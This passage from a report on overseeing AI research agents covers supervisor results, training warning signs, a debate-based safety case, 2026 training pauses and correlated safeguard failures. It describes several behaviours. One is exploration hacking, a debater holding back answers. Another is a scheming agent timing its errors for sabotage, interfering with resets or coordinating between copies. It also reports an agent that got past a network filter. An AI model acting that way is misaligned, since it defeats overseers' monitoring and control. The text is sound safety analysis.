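| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

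The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing run, yet even the best raised the success rate by less than half. A developer who counted only interventions would have thought oversight was nearly perfect. False alarms did little harm because the agents usually completed the task anyway.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures afterwards than at preventing them live. When it saw a complete run and knew it had failed, its single correction raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two. Still, a developer should choose a supervisor by how well it prevents failures, since skill at explaining them may not carry over.

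The results come from one simulated environment, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The agents' mistakes were also unintentional, and each task ended with an exact check. A supervisor of safety research would have no such check, and might face an agent that had learned which mistakes the supervisor overlooks.

### Signals to watch during training

The clearest warning is that measured reward rises while quality, as judged by careful audits, does not. Small audits can miss this. If the share of correct reports falls from 70% to 60%, a developer needs to audit about 350 reports before the fall and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with the same probability takes nearly 1,400 reports each time. Because audits this large take so much work, it makes sense to run a few of them at times fixed in advance, and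 to pause training at each one until the results are in.

An unexplained jump in reward, or in any measure of harm, is another reason to pause, because the agent may have found an exploit rather than learned a real skill. Harm that rises together with reward is much more serious because training reinforces it. In Road Runner, deaths had jumped a few times before the agent discovered its new trick, but its reward fell each time, so training discouraged the deaths. A developer who regularly saves copies of the agent can compare its behavior just before and after the jump, and resume from the earlier copy if the cause is an exploit.

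The third signal is written reasoning that becomes less informative, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Shorter reasoning can be more efficient, but a monitor that relies on it may miss more. The developer can plant known misbehaviour in both models' records and check whether the monitor still catches as much. If it catches less, the developer has lost a safeguard and should stop relying on the monitor when deciding whether to continue.

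These signals are reasons to stop and investigate, though none of them proves that an agent is unsafe. An agent can also be unsafe without producing any of them, so continuing requires a positive argument that the agent is safe.

### Four claims to defend before going ahead

Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument, called a safety case, for a research agent trained by debate. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. A version of the agent trained as a checker then debates several times whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

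The developer has to defend four claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent nearly as good at debate as it can be | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | Proof that the agent isn't holding back |
| An agent that debates this well is almost always right | A proof about the debate rules, and trials of human judges on questions with known answers | Assurance that judges make no systematic errors where nobody knows the answer |
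| Its error rate stays low in use | Every answer and action goes through debate, and retraining continues | Protection when one error matters before retraining |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The offline datacentre, the resets and an analysis of possible sabotage | A way to rule out slow, subtle sabotage or coordination between sessions |

The largest gap is in the first claim. If a debater held back strong counterarguments to keep training from reinforcing them, its performance would level off and the developer would think it had finished learning. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say that nobody knows how to rule it out. They suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate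 how much the debater should have been able to discover.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a session and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of two. If the errors are independent and sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage in one session is about 1 in 20,000. If it requires only one, the chance is 86%. But a scheming agent wouldn't make its errors independently, and might save them for a session in which they could do serious harm. The resets are meant to prevent such planning, but Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with them, or that copies of the same agent might coordinate without communicating.

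They mean questions such as how a software agent should store context, where a wrong answer usually just wastes some work. A developer might eventually be able to defend all four claims for work like that. But in a report that the next model is safe, one mistake could lead to that model's release. The fourth claim then fails, and so does the third, since retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that even the low-stakes argument isn't strong with current techniques.

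### OpenAI's proposal and the pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before continuing frontier training. If the argument in the safety case failed, training would wait.

That year's pauses, by contrast, came after something had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

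On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once confident that it had additional safeguards.

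These pauses limited further harm while the companies investigated, but they depended on someone noticing an incident. A pause also doesn't determine what would justify restarting. The filter failed just over three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, which suggests that confidence in new safeguards is a weak standard for restarting. A safety case would at least have to list the routes by which an agent could reach the outside world. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes no connection at all, which is a much stronger condition than a filter.

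Requiring a safety case would do little good if the developer alone judged it, or if its main evidence came from the research agent's own reports. An outside reviewer would need access to the test records and the authority to reject the safety case.

### Safeguards that fail together

Since no single method is reliable enough, developers combine several and hope that one catches what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of combining them depends on their failures being independent. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten still fail together 10% of the time.

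The failures of real safeguards are often partly correlated. Suppose a developer uses a critic, a debate and a live supervisor, and each fails to stop a dangerous report 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in 0.1% of cases. But suppose that in 5% of cases the report rests on a mistake that the human reviewers share. All three safeguards then fail, because the reviewers dismiss the critic's objection and pick the wrong winner of the debate, and the supervisor learned from their verdicts. If the failures are otherwise independent, the combined failure rate is just over 5%, about fifty times higher. Adding safeguards that rely on the same reviewers can't bring it below 5%.

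Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three may fail if judging a task is no easier than doing it, and so may debate. Methods that find and alter a model's internal representations don't depend on judging being easier than doing. Dung and Mai judge that debate and these internal methods share only one of the seven weaknesses, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training.

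The paper presents its analysis as exploratory, and it contains at least one inconsistency. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. The ratings are also judgements about whether a weakness exists, and they don't measure how often two methods fail together. A developer can measure this for its own safeguards by testing them all on the same planted flaws and counting the flaws that none of them catches.

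An unreliable safeguard can still be worth adding if it fails for different reasons than the others. In the example with three safeguards, a fourth that failed 30% of the time, independently of the others, would cut the combined failure rate from 5% to 1.5%. Keeping the datacentre offline could be such a safeguard against an agent that tries to escape, because the lack of a network connection stops it whether or not a reviewer understands its work. It does not protect against a false conclusion that the developers carry out of the datacentre themselves.
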